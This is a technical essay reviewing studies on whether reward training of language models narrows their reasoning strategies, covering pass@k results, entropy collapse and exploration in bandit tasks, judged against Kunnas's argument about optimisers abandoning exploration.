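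Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent, while a trained model solves the first in 60 per cent and never solves the second. The trained model's average pass@1 is much higher, at 30 per cent compared with 6 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second. Its average pass@128 is therefore about 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

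*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

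A model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning, which could inflate such results. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had answered 25 of them correctly, and for 24 of those it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning.

They also raised the trained model's temperature until its choices were as varied as the base model's, but it still did worse than the base model over many attempts. This supports Kunnas's claim that extra randomness won't bring back what training has removed, at least in this case.

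But pass@k can miss a loss of strategies, because a model that can solve each problem in only one way scores as well as one that can solve it in ten. One method that Moussa and colleagues tested scored 73.7 per cent on pass@128, against the base model's 73.6, but produced fewer distinct correct strategies.

### Whether training can also add new solutions

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the gains and losses that make up a net fall in pass@k. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems 20 times over. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable.

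Most of the damage came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. A problem that the model solves in 1 per cent of attempts already has a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Further training on that problem can hardly raise the figure, but still makes the model rely more on the solutions it already produces most often.

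Training the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts instead raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. There were no successes to reinforce, so the updates only made the failed attempts less likely, which made other attempts more likely. This is close to what Kunnas means by switching when a strategy fails.

A gentler version, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, raised pass@1 on a set of olympiad problems from 28.5 to 37.1 per cent and left pass@256 at 78.5 per cent. On a 30-problem competition paper from 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three problems. These results don't quite meet Kunnas's condition for refutation, because nobody checked whether the newly solved problems needed a strategy that was rare in training.

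*ProRL* (2025) makes a stronger claim for training. It reports that after prolonged reward training, a small model used new strategies to solve problems that its starting model had failed however many times it tried. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) cites *ProRL* as evidence that long training can partly extend what a model can solve. Length alone can't explain this result, since longer training made matters worse in Chen and colleagues' experiment. *ProRL* also used a much wider range of tasks and took steps to stop the model's choices from narrowing, which probably mattered more than length.

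Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can also extend the range. A model trained this way did better than its base model at every number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the plausible explanation that ordinary reward training can only reweight attempts the model already makes, whereas a search procedure or another model can supply new ones. This fits well with Kunnas's point that an optimiser loses something by destroying other agents.

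### Why reward training narrows a model's choices

Policy entropy measures how spread out a model's choices are. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy (H) is zero when the model always makes the same choice. In Kunnas's coding example, it falls from 0.85 to 0.10. The quantity e^H is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. In this example, it falls from about 2.3 to 1.1. Researchers usually calculate entropy for each token and average the results, so it is only a rough measure of variety in strategy.

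Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in reward training unless developers intervene, and that performance then levels off. Across many training runs, they fitted the relation

R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is the model's score and a and b are constants. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, for instance, a model with two effective options per token scores 0.4. Going down to one option raises the score to 0.6, and the model then has no entropy left to lose, so 0.6 is the most it can reach.

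Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to a covariance between how likely a choice already is and how much the update raises it. Rewarding a likely choice makes the model more predictable, and rewarding a rare one has the opposite effect. Training tends to reinforce likely choices, so entropy keeps falling.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) works out how this affects a model's strategies, using an idealised version of the update. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model uses strategy A 70 per cent of the time and strategy B 30 per cent of the time. A solves 60 per cent of problems, and B solves 40 per cent, including some that A can't solve.

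| Amount of training (τ) | Share of attempts using B | Pass@1 | Chance of solving a B-only problem in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 54.0% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 58.9% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 59.8% | 63% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 60.0% | 13% |

The last stage of training adds 0.2 percentage points to pass@1 and makes most of the B-only problems practically unsolvable, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This happens because the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem. Liu proves that if the model could learn a separate mix for each problem, this idealised training would never make it worse at any of them.

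Liu concludes that reward training "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". This follows largely from the assumptions of Liu's model, which has a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, so training can't discover a strategy or improve one. Liu didn't train any language models to test the conclusion, and the gains that Chen and colleagues found suggest that these assumptions don't hold for real language models.

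The relation between entropy and score isn't fixed either, since a model can keep more entropy and still score higher. Cui and colleagues designed an update that limits changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their summary for an open-source training library, this kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did. It also raised the average score over seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters, but only from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for one with 7 billion.

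### Choosing between options over many rounds

A model that tries to solve a mathematics problem 128 times learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Bandit tasks are a better test of exploration because the model sees the result of each choice before making the next.

The newest of these studies find that language models explore badly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. They usually committed to one agent within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stayed with the worse one to the end. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports similar rigidity when models choose between two slot machines, and finds that a higher temperature mostly changes their visible behaviour without changing the underlying strategy.

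*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) is relevant to Kunnas's prediction about models that say they are unsure. Models that reason in writing before they choose mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of cases, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with choosing rarer or more novel options. The association appeared when the researchers gave the models a tool that estimated uncertainty. The models may therefore have lacked a usable measure of their own ignorance, which an agent needs to work out the value of information.

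None of these three results shows that training caused the problem, because none compares a model before and after training. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, and their result goes against Kunnas. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models ten buttons with unknown average payoffs and 50 rounds to press them. The smallest model tried only about 40 per cent of the buttons and the largest about 65 per cent. Both soon settled on the best of those they had tried.

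The largest model often failed to explore even when it had worked out how to. Schmied and colleagues asked it to apply a standard bandit rule similar to Lai and Robbins's, and it worked out the right button 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent, it pressed the button that looked best among those it had already tried.

They then used reward training on the smallest model, which made it explore more. The share of buttons it tried fell at first but ended at about 50 per cent. The model also became less likely to copy whichever action it had just seen most often. When an action had appeared up to ten times in a row, the model's rate of repeating it fell from 70 to 35 per cent.

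The difference from mathematics is probably due to what the reward covers. Ordinary mathematics training rewards an attempt only for its own answer, so an unusual method earns nothing for what it might reveal. In Schmied and colleagues' training, pressing a new button is also credited with the rewards from later rounds. If the button turns out to be good and the model keeps pressing it, the update reinforces the decision to try it. The training can therefore favour exploration as a means to a higher score, without rewarding exploration itself.

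When Schmied and colleagues added a simple curiosity reward, a bonus of 1 for trying each untried button, the share of buttons tried rose from about 50 to 70 per cent, and the model lost less reward overall. Making the models try every button first helped even more, and the largest model then did almost as well as the bandit rule. The models were fairly small. Every button was listed from the beginning, so the experiments test only exploration of known unknowns.

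### Whether this is the trap Kunnas describes

The evidence largely supports Kunnas's first prediction. Reward training usually makes a model rely on fewer strategies while its scores improve, although developers can prevent much of this narrowing. His prediction about switching has less support, and the opposite happened in the bandit experiment.

But a correct prediction supports his argument only if the models narrow because exploring no longer seems worthwhile. The training update doesn't estimate the value of exploring. In the example with strategies A and B, it favours A because A has the higher success rate, and it would do so just as quickly whether B had been tried ten times or ten million. A pure optimiser would treat those two cases differently, because after only ten tries B might still be the better strategy.

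The drop in exploration also comes too early to fit Kunnas's prediction that exploration fades as an agent's model approaches reality. Entropy falls early in training, when the language model still has plenty to learn. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 was already falling while pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent. An optimiser that knew it was getting more than half of its problems wrong would have good reason to keep looking for better methods.

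The results fit better with the weaker version of his argument, in which an agent is more confident than it should be. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the models whose entropy collapses most are also the worst calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy least well. It is also unclear how much a narrowed model has lost. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. If the same is true of strategies, some that seem lost may remain in the model, and further training could make them likely again.

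The remedies all come from developers, not from the models. Cui and colleagues restrict certain updates, Moussa and colleagues add an archive, and *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the signal that determines which choices training reinforces. Kunnas could say that he recommends such rules, since the part of the system that seeks reward can't remove them. But the developers' own reason for exploring is instrumental. They want variety because it improves scores, and they would drop an entropy bonus that didn't help.

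A more direct test of his mechanism would use an agent that chooses its own experiments and has a tool for estimating uncertainty, like the one in the biochemical study. Researchers could lower the tool's uncertainty estimates without changing the agent's past results or the possible rewards. If the agent then ran fewer experiments, this would show that its exploration depends on its confidence, as Kunnas assumes. They could then add a hazard that the tool doesn't cover and see whether the agent stops experimenting too soon to find it.
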